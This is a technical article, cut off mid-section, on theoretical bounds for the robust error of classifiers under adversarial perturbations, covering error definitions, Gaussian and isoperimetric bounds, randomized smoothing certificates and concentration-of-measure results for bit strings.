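# Theoretical bounds on robust classification error under adversarial perturbations

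## What robust error is and what a bound on it says

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one of a fixed list of labels. Its ordinary error is the probability that it returns the wrong label on a random input. Its robust error is the probability that an adversary can make it return a wrong label by altering a random input within a stated limit. Robust error can be much higher than ordinary error. The theory of robust error concerns how low this error can be on a given distribution and how many training examples a learner needs to reach that level.

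In 2013 and 2014, the research groups of Biggio and Szegedy independently found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input make otherwise accurate classifiers fail. Szegedy's group called the altered inputs adversarial examples (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019, *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*).

### Perturbations and the two error rates

A classifier f predicts the label of an input x, whose true label is y. The pair (x, y) is drawn at random from some distribution. The perturbation set N(x) contains every input that an adversary may substitute for x. In principle it can be almost anything, but in most results it is a ball of radius ε, meaning all points within distance ε of x.

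The shape of a ball depends on the distance used. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the coordinates. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate. The survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) lists both among the usual measures of an attack's strength. The two can differ greatly for the same attack. If an adversary brightens each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01, the perturbation has ℓ∞ size 0.01 and ℓ2 size 1. For strings of bits, the natural choice is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ.

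With this notation,

ordinary error: R₀(f) = P( f(x) ≠ y )

robust error: R_ε(f) = P( f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in N(x) ).

Robust error equals standard error at ε = 0. It never decreases as ε grows, because a larger ball still contains every perturbation available to the adversary in a smaller one.

The definition requires only that a suitable x′ exist. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that one may exist even when finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation, and this difficulty does not reduce robust error. When researchers attack a trained network and report its error rate on the altered inputs, that rate is a lower estimate of robust error, since a better attack might have found perturbations that this one missed.

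### Which label counts after the perturbation

The formula for R_ε(f) contains an easily overlooked choice of which label to compare with the classifier's answer. Suppose a ground-truth function c gives the correct label of every possible input, including those the adversary makes. When the adversary changes x to x′, we can compare f(x′) with c(x), the label of the original input, or with c(x′), the label of the perturbed input.

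The formula uses c(x). The perturbed input keeps its original label, and any other answer is an error. The alternative is to call an attack successful only if x′ lands in the error region, the set of inputs on which f and c disagree:

error-region robust error = P( f(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ in N(x) ).

Gourdeau and colleagues call the original-label version of robust error "constant in the ball" and the error-region version "exact in the ball". Diochnos and colleagues call the original-label version "corrupted instance".

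A small example shows the difference. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], let the true label be 1 when x ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let ε = 0.1. Suppose one classifier also uses a threshold of 0.5 and another uses a slightly different threshold.

| Classifier's threshold | Ordinary error | Robust error (original label) | Robust error (error region) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

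The classifier with its threshold at 0.50 matches the true labels everywhere, so it has no error region and its error-region robust error is zero at every radius. An adversary can still push any x between 0.4 and 0.6 across the threshold, and all of those points are failures under the original-label definition. For the classifier with its threshold at 0.55, the error region runs from 0.50 to 0.55, and its ε-expansion (the region together with everything within 0.1 of it) runs from 0.40 to 0.65. Moving the threshold by 0.05 therefore raises the error-region robust error from 0 to 0.25 but leaves the original-label robust error at 0.2.

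Under the original-label version, even a perfect classifier can have high robust error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the unit interval is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every point correctly has ordinary error 0 but robust error 100%, because the adversary can move any point into the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% error on both measures, so it is more robust. Gourdeau and colleagues note that parity functions on bit strings behave the same way, since flipping one bit changes the correct answer and the correct function therefore has robust error 100%. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains that when the adversary may substitute any input, a constant function minimizes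 the original-label version, while the target function minimizes the error-region version.

The error-region version is sometimes stricter than the original-label version. Monotone conjunctions, functions that return 1 only when every bit in some fixed list is 1, provide an example when the inputs are uniformly random bit strings. Suppose the true function's list has two bits, and the classifier's list has those two and eighteen more. On a typical input with true label 0, an adversary must flip about ten bits before the classifier answers 1, so the classifier looks robust by the original-label measure. But one or two flips are enough to make the true label 1 while the classifier still answers 0. Diochnos and colleagues proved that the definitions differ in this way for monotone conjunctions, and they therefore argue that the error-region version should be the default. Gourdeau and colleagues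 also prefer it.

The case for the original-label version is mostly practical. Evaluating it takes only the label of x and the classifier, whereas the error-region version requires the true labels of inputs that nobody has labelled. It also makes sense when labels are noisy and there is no function c. The two versions agree when perturbations are too small to change the true label of any input that actually occurs, which is usually assumed for images. For example, a stop sign with a few altered pixels is still a stop sign. The general impossibility results of 2018 mostly concern the error-region version, while most of the theory of learning from samples uses the original-label version, so a bound on one does not automatically apply to the other. "Robust error" without qualification means the original-label version.

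### Ordinary error plus instability

Proofs often control robust error by splitting it into a part about accuracy and a part about consistency. The consistency part is the instability of f, the probability that the classifier gives two different answers within distance ε of a random input, whatever the true label:

I_ε(f) = P( f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ in N(x) ).

Then, for every classifier and every distribution,

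R_ε(f) ≤ R₀(f) + I_ε(f).

Suppose some allowed x′ has f(x′) ≠ y. Either f is wrong at x, which is an ordinary error, or f is right at x, in which case f(x′) differs from f(x) and f is unstable at x. The probability that at least one of these two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so robust error is at most ordinary error plus instability.

In the threshold example with the classifier at 0.55, ordinary error is 0.05 and instability is 0.20, so the bound is 0.25, while the true robust error is 0.20. The bound is higher because it counts inputs between 0.50 and 0.55 twice, since they are both misclassified and unstable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues avoid the double count with a "boundary error" that covers only the unstable inputs that f classifies correctly. Ordinary error plus boundary error equals robust error exactly.

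Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, explain why the looser version is useful. For a fixed classifier and radius, instability depends only on the distribution of the inputs, not on the labels. It is therefore a purely geometric quantity, the probability that an input lands near the decision boundary. Little is lost by using the sum of ordinary error and instability. If f gives two answers within the ball around x, at least one of them is wrong, so robust error is never below instability. It is also never below ordinary error, so the sum is at most twice the robust error.

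The inequality fails for the error-region version. Suppose x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, ε = 0.4, and the label changes from 0 to 1 at a true threshold of 0.3, while the classifier uses a threshold of 0.5. The classifier is correct on both inputs and constant on the ε-ball around each, so ordinary error and instability are both zero. But an adversary can move 0 to 0.35, where the true label is 1 and the classifier predicts 0, so error-region robust error is one half.

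### Three kinds of bound

Results in this field differ in what they hold fixed, and much apparent disagreement between papers comes down to that.

Some bounds on robust error are lower bounds that apply to any classifier with a given ordinary error. For example, if a classifier is wrong on at least 1% of inputs, then an adversary with radius ε can make it wrong on at least a fraction p of inputs. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved a general theorem of this type in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. The best-known special cases come from the ε-expansion lemmas for the sphere, Gaussian space and the cube. The proofs give a lower bound on the probability of the ε-expansion of the error region. Because these theorems assume some ordinary error, they don't constrain a classifier that has none. Under the error-region definition, no theorem could, since the true labeling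 function has zero robust error.

Other theorems give a lower bound on the robust error of every classifier, however accurate. The underlying argument, as given in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019), starts with two inputs that have different labels and overlapping perturbation sets. The adversary can turn both into the same point, and any label the classifier gives that point is wrong for at least one of them. If the distribution contains many such pairs, every classifier must fail often. On the striped interval, every point belongs to such a pair, because each point of a 0-stripe can be matched with the point ε further along, in the neighbouring 1-stripe. Every classifier therefore fails on at least half of the interval, so the constant classifier's robust error of 50% is the best possible. The optimal robust error is the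 lowest robust error that any classifier can reach on a known distribution. It depends on the distribution and the perturbation set but not on training.

Upper bounds for a classifier learned from n samples run the other way. A typical one holds with high probability over the draw of the training set:

R_ε(learned classifier) ≤ benchmark + a term that shrinks as n grows.

The shrinking term depends on how rich the class of candidate classifiers is, as measured, for instance, by its VC dimension (the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way). The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. It may be the lowest robust error within the class, the optimal robust error over all classifiers, or the optimal *ordinary* error, and the excess over each is a different quantity. On the striped interval, a learner that matches the optimal robust error still has a robust error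 of one half. Since the optimal ordinary error there is zero, its excess over that benchmark is one half, however much data it has.

### Two meanings of "minimax"

Papers use the word "minimax" in two senses, sometimes on the same page. One is a game between the classifier's designer and an adversary. The designer picks f to make robust error small, and the adversary then sees f and the input and picks the worst x′ for each input separately. Adversarial training is based on this idea of minimizing the average of a maximum. The trainer generates perturbed examples and fits the model to them.

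The statistical sense of worst case applies to a learning procedure. The learner commits to a rule for turning n examples into a classifier, and the rule is then judged on the distribution in a fixed class where it does worst. The minimax risk is the best worst-case value that any rule can achieve, and the minimax rate is how fast this risk falls as n grows. In their 2026 paper on nonparametric classification, Zhang and colleagues combine both senses in one expression, which takes the best learner against the worst distribution and measures performance by an error that includes the worst perturbation.

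### A worked example with two Gaussian classes

Robust error can be computed exactly in a simple Gaussian model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, x is Gaussian with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction, so the classes form two round clouds centred at μ and −μ. The classifier predicts the sign of the inner product of x and μ, which is +1 when x lies on μ's side of the plane midway between the centres.

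Only the coordinate of x along μ matters to this classifier. Call it t. For the positive class t is Gaussian with mean ‖μ‖, the ℓ2 length of μ, and standard deviation σ. An ℓ2 perturbation of size ε changes t by at most ε, and the adversary achieves the full ε by pushing straight towards the other class. A positive input is therefore vulnerable exactly when t is at most ε, and the negative class is the mirror image. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

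R_ε(f) = Φ( (ε − ‖μ‖) / σ ).

For ‖μ‖ = 2 and σ = 1, the ordinary error is 2.3%. Robust error is 6.7% at ε = 0.5, 15.9% at ε = 1, and 50% at ε = 2, the same as random guessing. Instability at ε = 1 is 15.7%, so the previous inequality gives a bound of 18.0%.

This classifier's robust error is also a lower bound for all classifiers, as *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) shows. Suppose the adversary ignores the classifier and shifts every positive input by ε towards the negative class, and every negative input by ε towards the positive one. The shifted inputs again form two round Gaussian clouds, with centres at distance ‖μ‖ − ε from the midpoint instead of ‖μ‖. Every classifier has an ordinary error of at least Φ((ε − ‖μ‖)/σ) on these inputs, and its robust error on the original inputs is at least as high as its ordinary error on the shifted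 ones. The formula is therefore the optimal robust error of the Gaussian model for ε up to ‖μ‖. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) derives the same value in terms of the distance between the two means, and Bhagoji and colleagues use optimal transport to derive the result for more general covariances and perturbation sets.

In this balanced case, one classifier minimizes both standard and robust error, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict. When class sizes are unequal, the two optimal classifiers generally differ, as Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) show in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*.

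The choice of distance matters a good deal even in this model. If the mean is spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, each coordinate has mean 0.02 and ‖μ‖ is still 2. An ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.01 can shift every coordinate by a hundredth of its standard deviation. Together, these shifts can move the input an ℓ2 distance of 1 along μ, so the classifier's robust error is again 15.9%.

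## 2018: small error regions on the sphere, in Gaussian space and in the cube

In 2018 several research groups used high-dimensional geometry to explain why a network that misclassifies very few random inputs can still have an error close to nearly every input it gets right. In a high-dimensional space, a set that fills a small share of the space can lie within a short distance of almost every point, and a classifier's error region can be such a set.

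### From the error region to robust error

Let E be the error region of a classifier, μ(E) its probability, and E_ε its ε-expansion. In the error-region sense, an adversary succeeds at x exactly when x belongs to E_ε, so

error-region robust error at radius ε = P( x is in E_ε ).

Diochnos and colleagues use this identity for bit strings, but it holds for any distance. The formula depends on the classifier only through E, so a lower bound on the expansion of every set with probability μ(E) is also a lower bound on robust error, whatever the classifier's architecture and training. Such a bound is called an isoperimetric inequality, and mathematicians had proved the ones needed here decades earlier.

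Some papers report the mean distance from a random input to the nearest error, instead of the robust error at one radius ε. This mean is the integral over all ε of one minus the robust error at ε, so a lower bound on robust error at every radius gives an upper bound on the mean distance.

### The isoperimetric lemmas

**The sphere.** Take the uniform distribution on the unit sphere in n dimensions. A cap is the part of the sphere that lies on one side of a plane. Among all sets of a given probability, caps have the smallest ε-expansion. For sets that cover at least half of the sphere, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use the explicit bound

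P(A_ε) ≥ 1 − √(π/8) · exp( −(n − 1)ε²/2 ),

with distance measured along the surface. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, expanding a half-sphere by 0.1 raises its share from 50% to 55%. In 500 dimensions the formula gives at least 94.8%. The reason is that a single coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.045 when n = 500, so nearly the whole sphere lies within 0.1 of the equator.

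**Gaussian space.** For a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² in every direction, half-spaces have the smallest expansion. If A has probability Φ(α), then

P(A_ε) ≥ Φ( α + ε/σ ),

with equality when A is a half-space. A set of probability 1% has α = −2.33, so an expansion of 2.33σ brings it to at least 50% and an expansion of 4.65σ to at least 99%. The dimension does not appear in the formula. It matters because a typical Gaussian vector has length σ√n, so in high dimensions 4.65σ is a tiny fraction of the distance between typical points.

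**The cube.** Images with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1 are points of the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. Nobody has found one family of shapes that always grows least in the cube, as caps do on the sphere and half-spaces do in Gaussian space, and the shape that grows least changes with ε. For example, we can cut the cube in half with the plane x₁ = 1/2, or with a diagonal plane through the centre. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the first half grows to 60% of the volume, and in high dimensions the diagonal half grows to about 64%. At a radius of 0.5, the first half fills the whole cube, while the diagonal half reaches about 96%.

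An inequality is still available without an extremal shape. If A has volume Φ(α), then for both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ distance

vol(A_ε) ≥ Φ( α + √(2π) · ε ).

Shafahi and colleagues derive the bound for the cube from the Gaussian lemma. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector gives a uniform distribution on the cube. The slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π), so this map shrinks every ℓ2 distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. Let B be the set of Gaussian points that land in A. Its Gaussian probability equals the volume of A, and every point within √(2π)·ε of B lands within ε of A. Applying the Gaussian lemma to B gives the bound. The ℓ∞ version follows because an ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius.

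### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) gave the clearest demonstration, using artificial data, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained networks to tell whether a point came from a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions, drawing from each sphere with equal probability. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

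They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss. After each step they moved the point back onto its own sphere, so its correct label never changed. From random starting points on the inner sphere, the mean distance to the nearest error they found was 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack may miss closer errors, so the true mean distance could be smaller.

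A simpler network shows how such errors can exist but almost never appear in random samples. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid centred at the origin, described by 500 coefficients, and the network classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, although well over half of its coefficients were outside that range. A random point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so the effects of the wrong coefficients average out, but an adversary can move the point towards the few directions where the boundary is most distorted.

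How far away could the errors have been? By the sphere lemma, the error region that stays furthest from a random point is a cap. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the mean distance d(E) is at most of the order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n, where μ(E) is measured on the inner sphere, and for large n the expression itself closely approximates the value for a cap. With 1% error and n = 500 it is

2.33 / √500 ≈ 0.10.

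The distance to the classifier's errors grows very slowly as the error rate falls. At an error rate of one in a million, the distance is 0.21, so reducing the error rate by a factor of ten thousand only doubles the distance.

To compare real networks with this limit, the group trained 60 models with three architectures and five training-set sizes, measuring error rate and mean distance at several points during training. The measured distances were always close to the limit, and a network with eight layers and 29 million parameters followed nearly the same curve as the simple ellipsoid network. A few measurements lay slightly above the curve, which noise in the estimates can explain. The network with no observed errors is too accurate to place on the plot, but an error rate of one in ten million would allow a mean distance of up to 0.23, so its mean distance of 0.18 is compatible with the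 bound and somewhat below that maximum.

Any classifier with the same error rate on this dataset would have errors at about the same distance or closer, so the nearby errors can be explained without any property specific to neural networks. By the same argument, a typical misclassified point has correctly classified points close to it. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that one cannot expect to recognize an adversarial example on the spheres by some special property, because most ordinary errors are also small perturbations of correctly classified points.

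But the bound constrains only classifiers that make errors. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point out that checking whether a point's length exceeds 1.15 classifies this dataset perfectly, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can change the result. The optimal robust error on the spheres is therefore zero at small radii. Training can also find an error-free classifier. When Gilmer and colleagues gave the ellipsoid network an unlimited supply of fresh points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range. The other networks are vulnerable because of the small error they retain.

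### A bound that needs no errors

Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem that applies even to classifiers with no ordinary error. For a class c, they expand the region where the classifier gives any label other than c, rather than the error region, and consider how much of class c lies nearby. This bounds robust error in the original-label sense for inputs of class c.

The theorem has two conditions. The classifier must give the label c to at most half of the sphere, which is true of every label except possibly one. And class c must not be too concentrated. Let V_c be the highest density of class c anywhere on the sphere, relative to the uniform density. A class spread evenly over the whole sphere has V_c = 1, and a class spread evenly over a hundredth of it has V_c = 100. The theorem states that a random input from class c is either misclassified or within ε of a point with another label,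 with probability at least

1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp( −(n − 1)ε²/2 ).

The proof takes four steps.

1. Let R be the part of the sphere that the classifier labels c. Since R covers at most half of the sphere, its complement covers at least half.
2. By the isoperimetric lemma, the ε-expansion of the complement covers at least 1 − δ of the sphere, where δ = √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).
3. An input of class c is safe only if it lies in R and further than ε from the complement of R. It must therefore lie outside the expansion, in a set that covers at most δ of the sphere.
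4. The density of class c is at most V_c times the uniform density, so an input of class c falls in this set with probability at most V_c · δ. With the remaining probability, the adversary succeeds.

In 500 dimensions with ε = 0.2, δ is about 0.00003. If class c covers the sphere evenly, at least 99.997% of its inputs are vulnerable. With V_c = 1,000 the guarantee is 97%, but it disappears once V_c passes about 34,000.

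The theorem measures distance along the sphere's surface, which is never shorter than the ℓ2 distance, and the ℓ2 distance is never shorter than the ℓ∞ distance. The guarantee therefore also holds for both distances with the same ε. It is less informative for ℓ∞, because a typical coordinate of a point on this sphere has size 0.045, so an adversary who can change every coordinate by 0.2 can replace the input almost entirely.

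### From the sphere to the cube

The proof for the cube is the same, with the cube lemma in place of the sphere lemma. Let U_c be the highest density of class c, where the uniform distribution on the cube has density 1. For any classifier that gives the label c to at most half of the cube, an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ adversary of radius ε succeeds on a random input of class c with probability at least

1 − U_c · [ 1 − Φ( √(2π) · ε ) ].

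The bracket is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The paper's simplified formula has 2πε² in the exponent, twice what the Gaussian tail gives. For a class spread evenly over the cube, at most 0.6% of inputs are safe at ε = 1, and fewer than one in three million at ε = 2. A radius of 2 is short compared with the cube's diagonal, which is √n, or about 55 for an image with 3,072 pixel values.

Shafahi and colleagues also give a bound for attacks that change only a few pixels, each by any amount. An adversary who can alter k of the n pixel values succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2U_c · exp(−k²/n). For an evenly spread class of 784-pixel images, altering 100 pixels is almost always enough.

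The choice of distance makes a large difference in the cube. Suppose a classifier's error region has volume 1% under the uniform distribution, so α = −2.33. The table compares the cube lemma's lower bound on its expansion with the actual expansion of one such region, the slab of points with x₁ ≤ 0.01.

| Perturbation | Lower bound for any region of volume 1% | Expansion of the slab |
|---|---|---|
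| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 14% | 51% |
| ℓ2, radius 1 | 57% | 100% |
| ℓ2, radius 2 | 99.6% | 100% |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 1.2% | 4.1% |

At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a common choice in experiments on images, the lemma guarantees almost nothing beyond the original 1%. Changing each of 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1.74, but the lemma has to cover every possible error region, including the slab. To reach the slab, an adversary must lower one particular pixel value, which the ℓ∞ limit allows to change by only 0.031, and changing other pixels does not help. So no bound that depends only on the volume of the error region can exceed 4.1% at this radius. Shafahi and colleagues likewise conclude that the weakness of their ℓ∞ result is mostly inherent in the cube.

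### The bounded-density condition

The theorem for the cube also depends on U_c, which is a serious problem for real images. Images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. At ε = 2, the theorem guarantees nothing once U_c exceeds about 3.7 million, and densities in 784 dimensions can easily be much higher. If a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of length s, its density is (1/s)⁷⁸⁴, which passes 3.7 million as soon as s falls below 0.98. Such a class stays within the limit only if every pixel varies across at least 98% of its range, independently of all the others. But in images of a digit, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and whole classes lie close to surfaces of much lower dimension. If they lie exactly on such a surface, U_c is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

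Shafahi and colleagues discuss this case and suggest adding a little uniform noise to each pixel. The noisy data have a finite density, so the theorem applies to perturbations of the noisy images. However, the density is still enormous. Noise of up to 0.05 in either direction around a single image gives a density of 10ⁿ, which is far too high for the bound to be useful at small radii.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) address this gap in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They note that people recognize images quite robustly, which is hard to reconcile with a general impossibility theorem. They prove that whether a robust classifier exists depends on how far the data concentrate on subsets of small volume. For data near a union of low-dimensional linear subspaces, they use this structure to construct classifiers with robustness guarantees. The high density that complicates the proof of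 the cube theorem can therefore make robust classification possible.

### Enlarged images

Many people believed that larger images are inherently easier to attack. The cube theorem seems to support this, because the typical distance between images grows with n while the theorem's ε does not. Shafahi and colleagues tested the idea by enlarging MNIST images, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. With ordinary training, networks for the enlarged images were far easier to fool than networks for the originals.

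But enlarging the images does not worsen the limits that apply to all classifiers. The group proved that if every classifier of the original images has robust error of at least p at ℓ2 radius ε, then every classifier of the enlarged images has robust error of at least p at radius bε, and the converse holds. Any classifier for large images can be used on small ones by enlarging them first. A perturbation of length ε in the small image becomes one of length bε in the large image, so whatever fools the combined system also fools the classifier for large images. The converse follows similarly, by averaging each block of pixels. Enlargement increases both the number of dimensions and the concentration of the data, and the two effects cancel.

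Networks trained on adversarial examples followed this prediction. Increasing the image size from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels doubled the perturbation needed to reach a given robust error, and increasing it to 112 × 112 doubled it again. The extra weakness of ordinarily trained networks on large images therefore resulted from a failure of training rather than from the higher dimension.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values and the same number of classes. CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of the difference to the data, since photographs vary in more ways than digits and are probably less concentrated. This is plausible, but they did not measure U_c for either dataset, and comparing trained networks cannot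 distinguish limits set by the data from limits set by training.

Gilmer and colleagues found a sign that ordinary training stays far from any such limit. They constructed a hypothetical error region for MNIST, a half-space along a direction in which the images vary widely, that contained 1% of the images. The mean distance from the images to this region was 6.59, compared with only 1.3 to the nearest errors of an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error. The error rate therefore leaves most of the vulnerability on MNIST unexplained, although it had accounted for almost all of it on the concentric spheres. In 2019, researchers began to estimate the limits directly from image data.

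### Image models in Gaussian noise

One way to apply an exact isoperimetric inequality to real networks is to choose a distribution for which the inequality is known. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, took a single image and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The noisy copies of the image follow a Gaussian distribution exactly, whatever the distribution of natural images may be. If the network misclassifies a fraction μ of the copies, with μ below one half, the Gaussian lemma limits the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error:

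median distance ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

This follows from setting the expansion bound Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ) equal to one half and solving for ε. Equality holds when the error region is a half-space. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the noise moves an image by about 5.5, more than twenty times as far.

Ford and colleagues tested five networks in total for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Some were trained normally, some on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 network adversarially. For each test image they generated 1,000 noisy copies and searched for the nearest error to each. In all five networks the median distance was close to the half-space bound. Adversarial training increased the distance on CIFAR-10, but mainly by lowering the error rate in noise, which raised the bound.

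This leaves little room for improvement unless the model makes fewer errors in noise, and such errors are hard to remove. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.6, a median distance above 5 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

The theorem applies to noisy images. A clean image is untypical of the noise distribution because it sits at the centre, while nearly all noisy copies lie at a distance of about σ√n. For clean images, Ford and colleagues have only an empirical comparison. If the decision boundary near an image were flat, the distance from the clean image to the boundary would also be −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), and most test images came close to this prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it most, with errors further away than a flat boundary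 would imply. In a clear exception on MNIST, an adversarially trained network that resisted small perturbations classified only 78.2% of images correctly in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Robustness around clean images can therefore improve while performance in noise gets worse, which is consistent with the isoperimetric bound.

### Half-spaces as the worst case for a certificate

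The Gaussian half-space can also be used to guarantee robustness. Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g, where g(x) is the label that f gives most often to copies of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives label A to a fraction p > 1/2 of these copies, and an adversary then shifts x by a vector δ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows that, among all base classifiers with the same p at x, the share of A falls most for the one that gives label A on a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier keeps at least as large a share, so g's label cannot change within this ℓ2 radius. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius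 is 0.58. No larger radius can be certified from p and σ alone, because the smoothed half-space classifier's label does change just beyond it. In practice p must be estimated from random samples, so the certificate holds with a chosen high probability. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images against ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was correct on 67% of unperturbed images.

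## 2018 to 2019: from the sphere to any concentrated distribution

The proofs for the sphere, Gaussian space and the cube differ mainly in the lemma about how sets expand. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a theorem that takes the growth of sets as its only input and holds for any distribution and distance.

### The concentration function

The concentration function measures how slowly a set can grow. For a distribution μ and a distance,

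h(p, ε) = the smallest value of μ(A_ε) among all sets A with μ(A) ≥ p.

By this definition, a classifier with ordinary error p has an error-region robust error of at least h(p, ε). In Gaussian space the half-space lemma gives h exactly. For most distributions nobody knows it exactly, and mathematicians usually bound it only for p = 1/2. They work with the shortfall

α(ε) = 1 − h(1/2, ε),

the largest share of the distribution that can lie further than ε from a set of probability one half or more. A distribution is concentrated if α is close to zero at radii that are small compared with the distance between typical points.

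Error regions normally cover much less than half of the distribution, so a bound on α does not apply to them directly. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues closes this gap:

- If μ(E) > α(ε₁), error-region robust error at radius ε₁ is more than one half.
- If also α(ε₂) ≤ γ, robust error at radius ε₁ + ε₂ is at least 1 − γ.

To prove this, suppose the ε₁-expansion of E covered at most half of the distribution. Then the set S of points outside it would have probability at least one half, and the ε₁-expansion of S would cover at least 1 − α(ε₁), which is more than 1 − μ(E). The probabilities of E and the expansion of S would add up to more than 1, so the two sets would overlap, and some point y in S would lie within ε₁ of an error. But then y would belong to the expansion of E, which contradicts the definition of S. So the expansion of E covers more than half of the distribution, and expanding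 it again by ε₂ brings the coverage to at least 1 − α(ε₂).

How large ε₁ must be depends on the space. A Lévy family is a sequence of spaces of growing dimension n in which α tends to zero at every fixed radius. In a normal Lévy family it does so at a Gaussian rate,

α(ε) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂ε²n),

with constants k₁ and k₂ that do not depend on n, and with distances scaled so that typical points are about 1 apart. Robust error then exceeds one half at any radius above √( ln(k₁/μ(E)) / (k₂n) ). Reaching 1 − γ takes a further √( ln(k₁/γ) / (k₂n) ). (The published statement puts both logarithms under one root, but the proof gives the sum of two roots.) These radii shrink like 1/√n for a fixed error rate, and they still tend to zero if the error rate itself falls with n, provided it falls more slowly than exponentially.

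The sphere, Gaussian space and the cube with ℓ2 distance are all normal Lévy families once their distances are scaled in this way. So are the rotations of n-dimensional space, the permutations of n objects under Hamming distance, and every product distribution under Hamming distance.

### Bit strings

A product distribution draws each of n symbols independently. For Hamming distance, Mahloujifar and colleagues use an inequality due to the mathematician Talagrand:

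μ(A_ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−ε²/n) / μ(A).

For strings of 10,000 bits and a classifier that is wrong on 1% of them, the right-hand side reaches one half when ε²/n = ln 200 ≈ 5.3, so an adversary who may flip 231 bits succeeds on at least half of all strings. With 304 flips, the adversary succeeds on at least 99%. For comparison, two random strings differ in about 5,000 bits. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the number of flips needed for the bound to reach one half from 231 to only 381. For strings of a million bits and 1% error, that number is about 2,300, which is ten times as many flips but only a tenth as large a share of the string.

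These numbers can be improved for uniformly random bits. Harper's 1966 isoperimetric theorem shows that the regions that grow least are then Hamming balls, such as the set of all strings with at most 4,884 ones. This set has a probability of about 1%, and a string with 5,000 ones is 116 flips away from it, half of what Talagrand's inequality gives. Talagrand's inequality has a looser constant, but it covers symbols of any kind, each with its own distribution.

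Training examples are also independent draws, so a training set is a string from a product distribution, with each example as one symbol. Suppose a deterministic learner trained on 10,000 examples has a 1% chance of producing a classifier with some undesirable property. By the same calculation, an adversary can raise this chance to at least 99% by replacing at most 304 of the examples with other correctly labelled ones.

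### Finding nearby errors in polynomial time

A defender might hope that nearby errors, like solutions to the problems cryptography depends on, exist but take too long to find. Random search can fail to find them, which gives this hope some support. If the error region is the Hamming ball above, flipping 230 randomly chosen bits changes the number of ones by only about 15, far short of the 116 required.

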